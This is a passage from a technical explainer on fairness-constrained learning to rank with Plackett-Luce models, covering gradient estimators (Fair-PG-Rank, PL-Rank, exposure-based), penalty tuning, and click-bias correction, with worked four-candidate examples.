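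| A1 | 2/3 | +0.0007 | −0.080 | −0.086 |
| B1 | 7/12 | +0.0006 | −0.070 | +0.086 |
| A2 | −1/2 | −0.0005 | +0.060 | −0.086 |
| B2 | −3/4 | −0.0008 | +0.090 | +0.086 |

Fairness requires lower scores for both A candidates and higher scores for both B candidates. This sample moves A1 and B2 in the right direction but B1 and A2 in the wrong one, because the method treats the whole ranking as a single action. The ranking favoured group A more than usual, so the step makes every placement in it less likely, including B1's good place at rank 2. Oosterhuis describes the same problem for utility, where one very relevant item at the top raises the reward for every placement below it.

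The two A scores still fall by a total of 0.020, and the two B scores rise by the same amount. Over many samples, the errors cancel and the changes approach those in the last column.

### The baseline

With the raw DCG of 2.2692, the sample would have changed the scores for utility by +1.51, +1.32, −1.13 and −1.70, about two thousand times as much as in the table. Every other order also has a DCG close to 2.27, so each update would strongly increase the probability of whichever ranking was sampled, and the sampling noise would be much larger than the small differences in DCG that matter.

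Singh and Joachims therefore subtract a baseline from u(r), the average utility for the current query. This does not change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all orders always add up to 1:

average of ∇ln P(r) = Σ P(r) · ∇ln P(r) = Σ ∇P(r) = ∇1 = 0

Any constant multiplied by ∇ln P(r) thus averages out to zero. The same subtraction works for the gap, as in the table.

In practice one has to estimate the baseline from the same N rankings. Each ranking then contributes to its own baseline, which multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/N. With ten rankings, the steps are 10% too short on average but still point in the right direction. If one subtracts this baseline from the utility but not from the gap, the penalty gets slightly more weight than the chosen λ. Computing each ranking's baseline from only the other N − 1 rankings avoids the shrinkage, and later estimators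 reduce the noise much further.

### The entropy term

As training for utility pushes the scores apart, the model stops sampling other orders and may settle early on a poor one. To prevent this, Singh and Joachims add γ times the entropy of the first draw, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, to the training objective, where pᵢ is the chance that item i takes rank 1. The entropy is highest when all items have the same chance.

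The entropy term also affects fairness, which makes λ harder to interpret. In the example, with γ = 1, it lowers the score of each A candidate by 0.077 and raises the score of each B candidate by the same amount. That is almost as much as the fairness penalty with λ = 1, and a hundred times as much as the exact utility gradient, so a ranker could reach nearly equal exposure even with λ = 0. The effect is large here because the four relevances hardly differ, but it occurs whenever one group has higher scores.

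Singh and Joachims used γ = 1 on the Yahoo data described below and no such term on their credit data. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (Yadav, Du and Joachims, 2019) starts with γ = 1 and divides it by three each time the validation results stop improving. This seems the better practice, since the final model then depends mostly on utility and λ. Either way, anyone comparing values of λ should use the same schedule for γ.

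### Sweeping λ or updating it

The usual way to choose λ is to sweep over several values, training a model for each and measuring its disparity. Yadav and colleagues then pick the most useful model among those that meet the disparity limit. A sweep shows the whole trade-off between usefulness and disparity, which helps if nobody has set a limit yet, but every value of λ requires a full training run.

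Training with a fixed penalty weight λ can also miss the exposure limit altogether. In our example, moving one unit of total exposure from group B to group A raises DCG by 0.01 and disparity by 1.13, so the added penalty outweighs the gain in DCG when λ exceeds 0.01 / 1.13 = 0.0088. With λ = 0.008, training puts group A on top more and more often, and disparity approaches its maximum of 0.387. With λ = 0.010, disparity falls to zero. No fixed λ reliably brings disparity to a limit of 0.1.

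Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this is a general weakness of fixed penalties. Their smallest example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. Every fixed penalty gives x = 0 or x = π/2, but the right answer lies between them. They also replicate an experiment in which training had to switch off half of a neural network's parameters. Finding a suitable penalty took seven training runs, two to bracket the target and five to narrow it down.

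They recommend changing λ during training instead. After each step, one sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (D − δ))

where η is a small step size. While disparity is above the limit, λ grows and the penalty becomes stronger. Once disparity is below the limit, λ shrinks and training can concentrate on utility. In a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%, this method came within a percentage point of the target for a wide range of step sizes. None of the fixed penalties they tried did.

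In the four-candidate example, updating λ would make λ and the disparity keep overshooting in turn, so the disparity would oscillate around the limit. Ramirez and colleagues solve their cosine problem only with a damped version of the update, which also reacts to how the violation is changing. They also acknowledge that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new data. Updating λ is still the better choice when a law or company policy sets a firm limit, provided one checks the limit on queries not used in training.

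Squaring the disparity is a simpler fix for the jump. With the penalty λ · D², the penalty rises faster as disparity grows, and in the example training settles at D = 0.0088 / (2λ). Limiting disparity to 0.1 then requires λ = 0.044. However, a squared penalty never brings disparity all the way to zero, because its effect weakens as D approaches zero.

### Why the average comes before the penalty

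The disparity formula averages the gap over rankings before taking the maximum with zero. Reversing the order would count gaps that cancel out across rankings. If all four candidates have equal scores, for example, both groups have the same expected exposure, so the gap in mean exposure averages zero. In any single ranking, however, one group is ahead, and the absolute gap averages 0.240.

A penalty on each ranking could therefore never reach zero. The smallest possible gap is 0.150, in orders such as A1, B1, B2, A2. Under a strong penalty, the model could approach this minimum by always placing A1 first and A2 last, although they are equally relevant. To share exposure fairly over many searches, the penalty has to apply to exposure averaged over rankings.

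Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, prefer to penalise each ranking separately, because someone who searches once sees only one. They prove that, for some collections of items and queries, no scoring model, including Plackett-Luce, can then reach the best trade-off between utility and fairness. This is because scoring models score each item on its own, but the fairness of a list depends on which items appear together. Their proof uses disparity in clicks rather than exposure, and it does not cover disparity averaged over rankings.

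### Splitting the samples

The bias that comes from squaring an estimated gap also affects training. The gradient of a squared disparity is a product of two averages:

∇(average gap)² = 2 · (average of gap(r)) · (average of gap(r) · ∇ln P(r))

If we estimate both factors from the same N rankings, the product contains N² pairs of rankings. In N of these pairs, a ranking meets itself, and those pairs contribute gap(r)² · ∇ln P(r), which on average is the gradient of the mean squared gap of single rankings. Instead of the squared average gap, training then minimises

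(1 − 1/N) · (average gap)² + (2/N) · (average of gap(r)²)

The second part penalizes each ranking and has the side effects just described. Its weight is 0.2 with 10 rankings and 0.002 with 1,000.

Using one half of the rankings for each factor removes the bias here too. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results makes better use of the data. Multiplying each ranking's gap(r) · ∇ln P(r) by the mean gap of the other N − 1 rankings goes further, using every pair except the N that cause the bias by pairing a ranking with itself.

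Yadav and colleagues square the disparity after averaging it over all queries, so the gradient of this term is proportional to the average disparity times the gradient of that average. Computing the average disparity over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so they use a running average of the disparities from recent steps. They point out that this estimate is also biased, because the earlier values were computed with earlier parameters, but it is less noisy than an estimate from a single query.

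The one-sided penalty has a similar weakness even without the square, because it applies only when the estimated average gap is positive. In the example, the true average gap is 0.119, but with 10 rankings the estimate is negative in about one batch out of twelve, and the penalty then switches off. A perfectly fair ranker, meanwhile, appears to have a disparity of 0.036 on average, because the maximum replaces negative estimates with zero. This matters especially when one updates λ automatically. With a limit of 0.01, λ would keep growing although the ranker is already fair. Taking a running average of the signed gap before applying the maximum reduces both errors.

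### Adding randomness or dropping a feature

Training can lower disparity by making the rankings more random or by making the model rely less on features that put one group at a disadvantage. Singh and Joachims built their synthetic dataset, described earlier, to show both effects. Relevance is the sum of two features, x₁ and x₂, whose true values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 3, but the model sees x₂ = 0 for every minority item.

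The model is linear, with score θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. If both weights are 2, a typical majority item has a score of 6 and a typical minority item has 3, so the majority item is 20 times as strong although the two groups are equally relevant on average. Training has two ways to reduce this advantage:

| Weights θ₁, θ₂ | Typical score, majority | Typical score, minority | Strength ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 6 | 3 | 20 |
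| 1, 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2, 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Halving both weights makes the rankings more random, but the ranker still uses the biased feature. Setting θ₂ to zero removes the typical difference between the groups but also discards useful information about majority items.

In the experiment, Fair-PG-Rank kept the two weights about equal when λ was small, which is best for NDCG. As λ rose towards 25, it both made the rankings more random and made θ₁ much larger than θ₂. The disparity fell, whereas the method described earlier, which ran a regression and then corrected the rankings, had raised it.

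This comparison supports training with the constraint, but the erased feature makes it an especially hard case for the correction method. A regression fitted to both groups together makes up for only part of the missing feature, underestimating minority items by about 0.7 points on average and overestimating majority items by about 0.2. If the regression had included group membership, it could have removed both errors and given the correction much better estimates. Yadav and colleagues found a similar cause in web-search data, where a relevance model underestimated one group by 14% and the other by 0.1%. With the true relevances, the same kind of correction brought disparity close to zero. The correction's weak point is therefore the relevance estimate, and training with the constraint helps most where one cannot correct that estimate directly, for example because the model is not allowed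 to use group membership.

When a trained ranker has low disparity, dividing its scores by a temperature below 1 and measuring again can help show why, because this makes the rankings less random. If disparity rises, training mostly added randomness, and strong candidates in both groups are losing exposure to weak ones. If it stays low, the two groups' typical scores are probably close.

### Results on real data

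Singh and Joachims first tested whether policy gradients produce good rankings at all. They trained PG-Rank, without a fairness penalty, on web-search data from Yahoo with 19,944 training queries and 6,983 test queries. Each document has 700 features and a relevance grade from 0 to 4. They compared it with published results for two established methods, a linear ranker called RankSVM and a set of boosted decision trees. NDCG@10 is the NDCG of the top ten results, and expected reciprocal rank is a measure based on a cascade model of the reader:

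| Ranker | NDCG@10 | Expected reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| RankSVM | 0.759 | 0.437 |
| PG-Rank, linear | 0.761 | 0.450 |
| PG-Rank, neural network | 0.771 | 0.454 |
| Boosted trees | 0.790 | 0.462 |

The linear version slightly beats the other linear method, and the neural network, which has a single layer of 32 hidden units, still does worse than the trees. Singh and Joachims drew only ten rankings per query and did little tuning, so these figures are preliminary. They also describe the most probable ranking for each query, which sorts by score. If the scores are good, the random rankings that a site would actually show will be less useful on average.

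A later experiment on the same data added a penalty for unfairness between individual documents. As the penalty's weight λ grew, disparity fell to zero and NDCG also declined. The curves for training and test queries were almost identical, so models that were fair on the training queries were also fair on new ones. However, the documents have no demographic groups.

The group fairness experiment used the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 people with 20 attributes each and labels them creditworthy or not. Each artificial query contained ten people, with four non-creditworthy for every creditworthy one, and the groups were defined by gender. With a linear model and 25 sampled rankings per step, increasing λ lowered the disparity on test queries from roughly 0.015 towards zero, but also lowered NDCG from about 0.8 to about 0.7. Five repeated runs gave similar results.

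This is weak evidence about real search engines or job sites. Nobody ranked these people in answer to a query. Each query also has only about two creditworthy people among ten, so in at least half of the queries one gender has none. That gender's merit is zero, and the disparity formula divides by merit, so only the remaining queries can give a meaningful average. The experiment does show that the penalty works as intended on data that Singh and Joachims did not generate themselves.

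### DELTR, a method without sampling

Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, had already added a fairness penalty to training with their method DELTR. It uses only each item's chance of taking the top place, which has an exact formula, so it needs no sampled rankings. The penalty is the squared difference between the groups' mean chances, and it applies only when a protected group, named in advance, has the lower mean. In an expert search test where the researchers had deliberately ranked women below equally expert men in the training data, a strong penalty improved both the women's exposure and the precision of the results. The main limitation is that the top place can be a poor guide to the rest of the list. In our example, the ratio between the groups is 2 at rank 1 but 1.19 for exposure overall. The penalty weight is also hard to set. Zehlike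 and colleagues used values from 3,000 to 50 million, because each person's chance is tiny in a list of hundreds and the squared difference is smaller still. In Singh and Joachims's experiments, DELTR barely changed the disparity even with weights of up to a million, but they measured exposure in proportion to merit, whereas DELTR is designed to equalize exposure.

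## Making the gradient estimates less noisy and cheaper

Fair-PG-Rank needs many sampled rankings because it credits every placement with the reward of the whole list. A better estimator divides the reward among the items and credits each placement with its own share. Utility is easy to divide because DCG is already a sum over ranks, but dividing a disparity between groups takes an extra step.

### Turning a disparity into relevance labels

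Oosterhuis showed in 2021 that the chain rule of calculus provides this step for any disparity that is a smooth function of the items' exposures. Take the squared gap between two groups, with exposure in proportion to merit as the target:

gap = Σ f(i) · E(i), and D = gap²

Here f(i) is 1 / (|A| · M(A)) for members of group A and −1 / (|B| · M(B)) for members of group B. The derivative of D with respect to one item's exposure is 2 · gap · f(i), so by the chain rule

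∇D = Σ 2 · gap · f(i) · ∇E(i)

Utility is Σ u(i) · E(i), where u(i) is the relevance of item i, and its gradient is Σ u(i) · ∇E(i). The two gradients have the same form, with 2 · gap · f(i) in the place of relevance. To maximise U − λ · D, we can therefore take any algorithm that maximises DCG and give it substitute labels:

ℓ(i) = u(i) − 2λ · gap · f(i)

For the four candidates with strengths 2, 2, 1 and 1, the gap is 0.119 and f(i) is 0.562 in group A and −0.568 in group B. With λ = 1, the labels are 0.756 for A1 and A2 and 1.015 for B1 and B2. The next training step therefore treats the B candidates as more relevant and raises their scores. The program recalculates the labels before every step, so they return towards the true relevances as the gap closes. At a gap of 0.0044, all four labels equal 0.885 and training no longer favours either group.

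The labels contain an estimate of the gap, which should come from different rankings than the gradient does. Using the same rankings brings back the bias from squaring an estimate. Oosterhuis's printed derivative for his own disparity measure, which compares pairs of items, already has the sign that lowers the disparity, so subtracting it as a penalty raises the disparity.

### Crediting a placement only with what follows

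Placing someone at rank 3 cannot change what stands at ranks 1 and 2. The *placement policy gradient*, also from 2021, therefore multiplies the derivative of each draw only by the rewards from that rank down:

gradient ≈ average over rankings of Σₖ ∇ln P(rₖ | items above) · Fₖ, with Fₖ = vₖ · ℓ(rₖ) + … + v_K · ℓ(r_K)

where K is the last rank shown. Once the items above are known, their rewards are constants, so dropping them leaves the average unchanged, just as subtracting a baseline does.

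We can try this on the ranking A1, B1, A2, B2 from the previous section. If we want to lower the plain gap, with λ = 1 and utility left out, the labels are −0.562 for A candidates and 0.568 for B candidates.

| Rank | Candidate | Reward at this rank | Reward from this rank down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | −0.562 | −0.240 |
| 2 | B1 | 0.358 | 0.322 |
| 3 | A2 | −0.281 | −0.036 |
| 4 | B2 | 0.245 | 0.245 |

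Without a baseline, the two estimators change the scores as follows:

| Candidate | Whole-list credit | Credit for what follows | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.160 | −0.160 | −0.086 |
| B1 | −0.140 | +0.282 | +0.086 |
| A2 | +0.120 | −0.093 | −0.086 |
| B2 | +0.180 | −0.029 | +0.086 |

The placement estimator now raises B1's score, because the rewards from rank 2 down are positive. It gets three of the four directions right, compared with two for whole-list credit.

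On a page that shows everyone, however, one should first subtract the last position weight from all the weights, as with the prefix-based exposure estimate. Without this step, placement credit is noisier than whole-list credit in the example: it takes about 510 rankings, rather than 410, to bring the typical error of the estimated gradient down to a tenth of the gradient's length. With the subtraction, placement credit needs only 130, because the exposure that every remaining candidate will get anyway no longer counts as a reward for the draws above.

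### PL-Rank, from first version to third

Automatic differentiation can compute the placement estimator, but a direct formula is faster. Oosterhuis derived one by collecting all the terms that belong to the same item. Let qⱼ(i) be the chance that item i had of being drawn at rank j. If i landed at rank k, the derivative with respect to its score is

**PL-Rank-1:** Fₖ − Σⱼ qⱼ(i) · Fⱼ, for j = 1 to k

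The first term is the reward that followed the item's placement. Oosterhuis calls the sum the risk, because if i had been drawn earlier, the rewards that actually followed might not have occurred. For A1 in the example, this gives −0.240 − 1/3 × (−0.240) = −0.160, as in the table.

Items that miss the page cause a problem. They have no placement, so only the risk term remains, and with ordinary relevance labels it is always negative. A highly relevant document that none of the sampled rankings happened to show will have its score lowered. The second version replaces the item's own observed reward with its expected reward at each draw:

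**PL-Rank-2:** Fₖ₊₁ + Σⱼ qⱼ(i) · (vⱼ · ℓ(i) − Fⱼ), for j = 1 to k

For an item that is not shown, Fₖ₊₁ is zero and the sum runs over all K ranks. A relevant document can now receive a positive gradient even if no sample contains it.

Both versions need about N · K · n steps for N rankings of K places from n items. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Learning-to-Rank at the Speed of Sampling*, removed most of this work. In a Plackett-Luce model qⱼ(i) is wᵢ / Sⱼ, where Sⱼ is the total strength still in the pool, so the strength can move outside the sum:

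**PL-Rank-3:** Fₖ₊₁ + wᵢ · [ ℓ(i) · Σⱼ vⱼ / Sⱼ − Σⱼ Fⱼ / Sⱼ ]

The two sums depend on the item only through its rank, so a program can compute them once per ranking as running totals and look up the entry for each item. This gives the same result as PL-Rank-2 in about N · (n + K · log n) steps, most of which are needed for sorting anyway. With 1,000 items and 100 places, that is roughly 2,000 steps per ranking instead of 100,000.

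The saving shows in the minutes needed for one epoch, a full pass through the training data. These figures are for MSLR-Web30k, a public collection of 30,000 web-search queries with 125 documents each on average, and 1,000 sampled rankings per query:

| Method | 5 places | 10 places | 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticRank, an earlier policy-gradient method | 14.2 | 25.5 | 353 |
| PL-Rank-2 | 10.3 | 18.9 | 185 |
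| PL-Rank-3 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 9.4 |

StochasticRank may still extract more from each sample. On Yahoo's data it was sometimes about as good with 100 rankings as PL-Rank-3 with 1,000.

The 2022 paper's formula for the reward in PL-Rank-3 has the wrong upper limit in its sum, so anyone implementing the method should follow the paper's pseudo-code instead. *Estimating the Hessian Matrix of Ranking Objectives for Stochastic Learning to Rank* (2024) gives the correct limit and extends the method to gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model that did best in the Yahoo comparison in the previous section.

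### How many samples each estimator needed in 2021

Oosterhuis compared the estimators on Yahoo, MSLR-Web30k and a third web-search collection, Istella, by training small neural networks to maximize the DCG of the top five results. The basic gradient needed 1,000 rankings per query to get close to the best result and had severe convergence problems with 10. The placement version came close with 100. PL-Rank-1 learned as well per epoch as the placement version, as expected, but took less time. With only 10 rankings, PL-Rank-2 was clearly ahead on Yahoo and Istella, but not on MSLR-Web30k.

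With equal training time, PL-Rank-2 reached a DCG of 19.38 on Istella, compared with 19.23 for the placement version and 18.75 for the basic gradient. The number of samples grew from 10 to 100 over the first 40 epochs. When the goal was to reduce disparity between items, PL-Rank had almost no lead over the placement version, and both were much faster than the basic gradient.

None of these estimators subtracted a baseline, which put the basic gradient at a particular disadvantage.

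### The exposure-based estimator

In July 2026 Oosterhuis, with Rolf Jagerman, Zhen Qin and Xuanhui Wang of Google DeepMind, revised the 2021 picture in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*. Their new estimator starts from the chance that item i lands at rank k, which is a sum over everything that could stand above it:

P(i at rank k) = Σ P(prefix) · q(i | prefix), over all prefixes of k − 1 items

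By the product rule, its gradient is the average over sampled prefixes of

∇q(i | prefix) + q(i | prefix) · ∇ln P(prefix)

The program can differentiate the first term directly. Only the second term relies on the log-derivative identity. The procedure is:

1. Draw N rankings from the model.
2. For every prefix of every ranking, compute each item's chance of coming next.
3. Form the prefix-based estimate of each item's exposure.
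4. For each item and each ranking, take the average estimate from the other N − 1 rankings as the baseline b(i).
5. Estimate ∇P(i at rank k) as above, multiply it by vₖ − b(i), and add up over the ranks.
6. Let the software multiply the resulting ∇E(i) by the derivative of the training objective with respect to E(i), as in the chain rule above.

Finally, to make the method convenient, the authors wrote a function that returns estimated exposures and passes the special gradient to the automatic differentiation software. An engineer can then write the disparity as an ordinary formula in terms of the exposures, typically in three lines or fewer, without deriving any gradients by hand.

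If the formula squares a gap, the engineer should call the function twice with different random numbers and multiply the two gaps, so that the gap and its gradient come from separate rankings.

### The error in the published baseline

While preparing the final version, the authors found that the baseline in step 5 was wrong, and they added a correction as an addendum. Subtracting a constant is harmless only if one subtracts it from every possible outcome. An item has K + 1 possible outcomes, since it can land at any of the K ranks or be left out of the list, and the published formula forgot the last one. On average it therefore computes

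∇E(i) − b(i) · ∇P(i is in the top K)

instead of ∇E(i). If the page ranks every item, P(i is in the top K) is always 1, its gradient is zero, and the error vanishes. On a shorter page it remains, however many rankings one draws.

Suppose a document has an average exposure of 0.6 on a page of ten. Landing at rank ten then earns 0.289 − 0.6 = −0.311, and missing the page earns 0, although tenth place is plainly better than none. The corrected formula gives −0.6 for missing the page. It does so by adding a term for this outcome:

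−b(i) · [ −∇q(i | prefix) + (1 − q(i | prefix)) · ∇ln P(prefix) ]

where the prefix is the first K − 1 items, and the term applies only to items that are not among them.

The error can be large. Suppose the page shows only the top two of our four candidates, again with strengths 2, 2, 1 and 1. If we raise both B scores by a small amount c, A1's exposure changes by −0.159 · c, but the published formula gives −0.061 · c on average. The training step for the group gap has the right direction but only about half the right size. With the fairness penalty switched off, the published formula even raises the B scores, although the correct utility gradient would lower them very slightly. The formula penalises items that have high exposure and are still competing for a place, so it spreads exposure more evenly, somewhat like the entropy term in Fair-PG-Rank.

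With the correction, the estimator is very efficient on this small page. The next table shows how many rankings each method needs before the typical error in the gradient of the group gap is a tenth of the gradient's length:

| Estimator, page of two | Rankings needed |
|---|---|
| Whole-list credit | 203 |
| Placement credit or PL-Rank-1 | 139 |
| PL-Rank-2 or PL-Rank-3 | 213 |
| PL-Rank-2 or PL-Rank-3, centred | 137 |
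| Exposure-based, no baseline | 29 |
| Exposure-based, corrected baseline | 7 |

The last row assumes the baseline is exact. A two-item page also makes the method look better than it would on a longer page, since only the first draw is random and the program handles the second exactly. PL-Rank-2 gains nothing here because it works best on long lists where most items never appear in a sample. "Centred" means we subtract the average of the four derivatives from each one. This removes noise without adding bias, because the exact derivatives always add up to zero and PL-Rank-2's estimates do so only on average.

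### What the 2026 experiments found

The 2026 experiments ran for up to 15,000 epochs, compared with about 40 in 2021, and used 32-bit numbers on graphics processors. Under these conditions, PL-Rank-3 became unstable. Its results started getting worse within the first 250 epochs, even on the training queries, so overfitting was not the cause.

The authors blame the running totals of vⱼ / Sⱼ and Fⱼ / Sⱼ, which can become enormous or tiny before multiplication by wᵢ brings them back to a normal size. A 32-bit number keeps only about seven significant digits. The published pseudo-code also updates Sⱼ by subtracting the strength of the item just placed. If that item's score is 18 points above that of the rest combined, the subtraction leaves exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the next step divides by it. One remedy is to use 64-bit numbers, as earlier experiments had. Another is to add up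 the remaining strengths from the bottom of the list and work with their logarithms, as the new estimator does.

These are the results for the top ten on MSLR-Web30k with 100 rankings per query, and on Istella-S, a smaller version of the Istella data:

| Estimator | NDCG@10, MSLR-Web30k | NDCG@10, Istella-S |
|---|---|---|
| PL-Rank-3 | 0.456 | 0.723 |
| Basic gradient with baseline | 0.477 | 0.746 |
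| Placement with baseline | 0.479 | 0.746 |
| Exposure-based, published baseline | 0.482 | 0.746 |

PL-Rank may have done worse partly because it had no baseline and used a much smaller network than the other methods. It used the smaller network because the large one made it even less stable. The comparison shows that PL-Rank-3 is a poor choice for long training in 32-bit arithmetic, but not that its formula is inferior.

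Without baselines, the methods ranked as they had in the 2021 study. The basic gradient, which uses whole-list credit, did worst, placement credit did better, and the prefix-based methods did best. Adding baselines improved every method by more than the gaps between them, and the basic gradient then did about as well as placement credit. Much of the advantage that the earlier study found for placement credit therefore disappears once both methods subtract a baseline.

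The new estimator had a small but consistent lead on MSLR-Web30k with 25 or more rankings per query. On both datasets, it needed about a third as many epochs to reach a competitive result. With two rankings per query, it did slightly worse than the basic gradient, probably because its baseline was too noisy.

All these runs used top-ten lists drawn from more than 100 documents on average, so they all contained the baseline error. The authors had no time to repeat them but announced a follow-up study with the corrected form. That study does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The corrected estimator may do better, because it follows the right gradient, or worse, if the accidental push towards spreading exposure helped. Until someone tests it, the lead of 0.003 over the placement version is weak evidence for either form.

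The same paper tested three fairness losses, which compare individual documents rather than demographic groups. With 100 or more rankings, the exposure-based and placement methods hardly differed. On the loss that avoids dividing by relevance, for example, both reached 0.043 on MSLR-Web30k and 0.093 on Istella-S. A group gap should be easier to estimate than thousands of pairwise differences, since the noise of individual items partly averages out within a group. The choice of estimator should therefore matter even less for group gaps, but this remains to be tested.

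### Relaxations, evenly spread noise and exact gradients

Gadetsky, Struminsky and colleagues (2019), in *Low-variance Black-box Gradient Estimates for the Plackett-Luce Distribution*, also reduce the noise, using a relaxation, which is a smooth approximation of sorting that can be differentiated directly. Its gradient has little noise but is biased, so they use it only as a correction. They take the basic gradient estimate for the real problem, subtract the basic estimate for the smooth problem, and add back a low-noise estimate of the smooth problem's gradient. This works only if the two problems share their randomness, which requires drawing new Gumbel noise that would have produced the same ranking. In a test with eight items, the uncorrected gradient estimate was too noisy to make progress, while the corrected versions converged.

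*Fast Slate Policy Optimization* (2023) argues that this takes extra computation and helps only if the smooth approximation is good. The methods above are simpler for exposure targets. A relaxation is more useful when the reward can't be split into one part per item, as with a penalty on the absolute gap in each individual ranking. In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh and colleagues used this estimator to train their Plackett-Luce rankers with such a penalty.

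In *Low-variance estimation in the Plackett-Luce model via quasi-Monte Carlo sampling*, Buchholz, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2022) change only the random numbers. They replace the uniform numbers used to generate the Gumbel noise, which form clusters and gaps, with a sequence that covers the range more evenly. This takes a few lines of code and no noticeable extra time. On logs from Amazon Music, the change improved the training objective by up to 4%, but the gain shrank as the number of rankings grew. In a separate test, estimates of placement probabilities improved less with 50 items than with 5.

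Their analysis also explains why drawing more rankings per query eventually stops helping. If a training step uses Q queries with N rankings each, the variance of the gradient estimate has one part proportional to 1/Q, because the queries differ, and another proportional to 1/(Q · N), because the rankings are random. Even a perfect estimator removes only the second part. Once that part is small, extra computation is better used on more queries.

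One can also avoid sampling altogether. In *Sample-Free Almost-Exact Estimation of Plackett-Luce Propensities for Off-Policy Ranking Estimators*, Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2025) compute the placement probabilities with the integral over Gumbel noise that an earlier section described as a race between clocks. They choose the integration points by Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard rule. In simulations with 200 documents per query, using 200 integration points took 0.07 seconds per batch and gave a smaller error than almost 19 seconds of sampling. Every step can be differentiated automatically, so the same calculation can also provide gradients.

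This method is attractive for group fairness because it estimates the gap and its gradient with almost no sampling error and needs neither a baseline nor separate batches. The number of steps grows with the square of the page length, which is manageable for a page of ten items. However, the method requires fixed position weights, and Knyazev and Oosterhuis tested only the accuracy of the probabilities, not training.

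### Choosing an estimator for a new project

A sensible default is the placement estimator with a baseline, about 100 rankings per query, and substitute labels whose gap comes from a separate batch. Its derivation is sound, it came within 0.003 of the best NDCG in the 2026 comparison, and ordinary automatic differentiation can compute it. It also works with a cascade model of attention, because the attention an item receives in that model depends only on the items above it.

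If the position weights are fixed and the page is short, the exact integral is worth trying first, with the placement estimator as a fallback. The corrected exposure-based estimator is a good option for teams that expect to try many disparities. RAX, a public library, includes the authors' estimator. Before using that or any other implementation, one should check that it includes the term for items left out of the list. PL-Rank-3 still makes sense for very long lists on ordinary processors, with 64-bit numbers.

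If the reward for a list cannot be broken down by item, the basic gradient with a baseline is the simplest choice. If its estimates are too noisy, a relaxation can help.

Whichever estimator is used, a test on four items can catch mistakes that don't show up in a learning curve. With scores of 0.693, 0.693, 0 and 0 and position weights of 1, 0.631, 0 and 0, the first two items should each have an exposure of 0.523 and the last two 0.293 each. The derivatives of the first item's exposure with respect to the last two scores should add up to −0.159.

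## Learning from clicks, biased labels and missing group data

So far, the training data has included the relevance of every item and the group of every person. A real job site rarely has such data. Its click logs depend on each candidate's position in the ranking, its relevance estimates may reflect employers' prejudice, and it has group labels only for users who chose to give them.

### Correcting clicks for attention

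Suppose a site has shown the order A1, A2, B1, B2 to 1,000 employers, and each of them clicks on every candidate they look at and find relevant. With logarithmic position weights, the site can expect these clicks:

| Candidate | Position weight | Clicks | Value of one click | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.000 | 890 | 1.00 | 890 |
| A2 | 0.631 | 562 | 1.58 | 890 |
| B1 | 0.500 | 440 | 2.00 | 880 |
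| B2 | 0.431 | 379 | 2.32 | 880 |

Judging by raw clicks, group A appears 1.77 times as relevant as group B, although the true relevances are 0.89 and 0.88. Exposure in proportion to merit would then require a ratio of 1.77, slightly more than the maximum of 1.752, so the ranker would keep group A on top. The next batch of clicks would show the same gap.

The usual remedy is inverse-propensity weighting, which weights each click by one divided by the propensity, the chance that the user looked at the item. Here the propensity is the position weight. Only half the employers see rank 3, so a click there counts as two clicks. Because the chance of a click is the position weight times the relevance, the weighted clicks give the right relevance on average. The position weight must come from the rank where the click happened, even if the new ranker would place the item elsewhere.

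The correction makes estimates for low-ranked candidates noisy. B2 gets fewer clicks and each one is given more weight, so it takes about 13 times as many searches to estimate B2's relevance as precisely as A1's. A candidate who never appears on the page gets no clicks, and no weighting can correct for that. If a Plackett-Luce ranker produced the logs, every candidate had some chance of appearing, so one can divide a candidate's clicks by the candidate's expected exposure under that ranker. Knyazev and Oosterhuis compute placement probabilities for this purpose.

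The weights also have to be right. Suppose attention falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, but the site corrects its clicks with the logarithmic weights. Group A then still looks 1.45 times as relevant as group B. Measuring the weights therefore matters even more here than in an audit, because any error in them becomes part of what the ranker learns about people.

### Why the usual merit constraint stays biased

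Yadav and colleagues combined this correction with a fairness penalty in FULTR (Fair Unbiased Learning-to-Rank). To estimate utility, they replace relevance labels with weighted clicks. This works because DCG adds up relevances, so if each estimate is right on average, the sum is too.

The usual merit constraint divides exposure by merit, which biases the result even when the merit estimate is unbiased. Suppose group B has two relevant members. Every employer sees the first, and half see the second. For a single search, the weighted clicks add up to 1 if the employer misses the second member and to 1 + 2 = 3 otherwise. The average is 2, which is correct. But the average of one divided by the estimate is (1 + 1/3) / 2 = 2/3, when it should be 1/2. Group B therefore appears to get a third more exposure per unit of merit than it does, and the penalty takes exposure away from it.

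This error always goes in the same direction, because the average of 1/x is never below one divided by the average of x. It tends to be larger for noisier estimates, so it mostly disadvantages groups that past rankings placed low. If nobody in a group gets a click, the formula divides by zero.

FULTR therefore uses the product form of the disparity, which avoids the division. For each query,

D = M(B) · E(A) − M(A) · E(B)

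where M and E are here the sums of merit and exposure over a group. The program computes the exposures from the new ranker, so only the merits contain random errors from the clicks. Each merit enters the formula as a simple factor, and the estimate of D is therefore right on average. FULTR then averages D over all queries and squares the result.

One could also sum exposure and estimated merit over all queries before dividing. The bias of this version disappears as the data grows. Yadav and colleagues show that this version is proportional to their own measure if total exposure is the same for every query and a group's exposure is unrelated to the number of relevant items.

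### Clicks on irrelevant items

Users also click by mistake. Suppose groups A and B each have ten candidates, two of them relevant in A and one in B, and employers click on 10% of the irrelevant candidates they look at. The estimated merits are then 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 for A and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for B, a ratio of 1.47 instead of 2.

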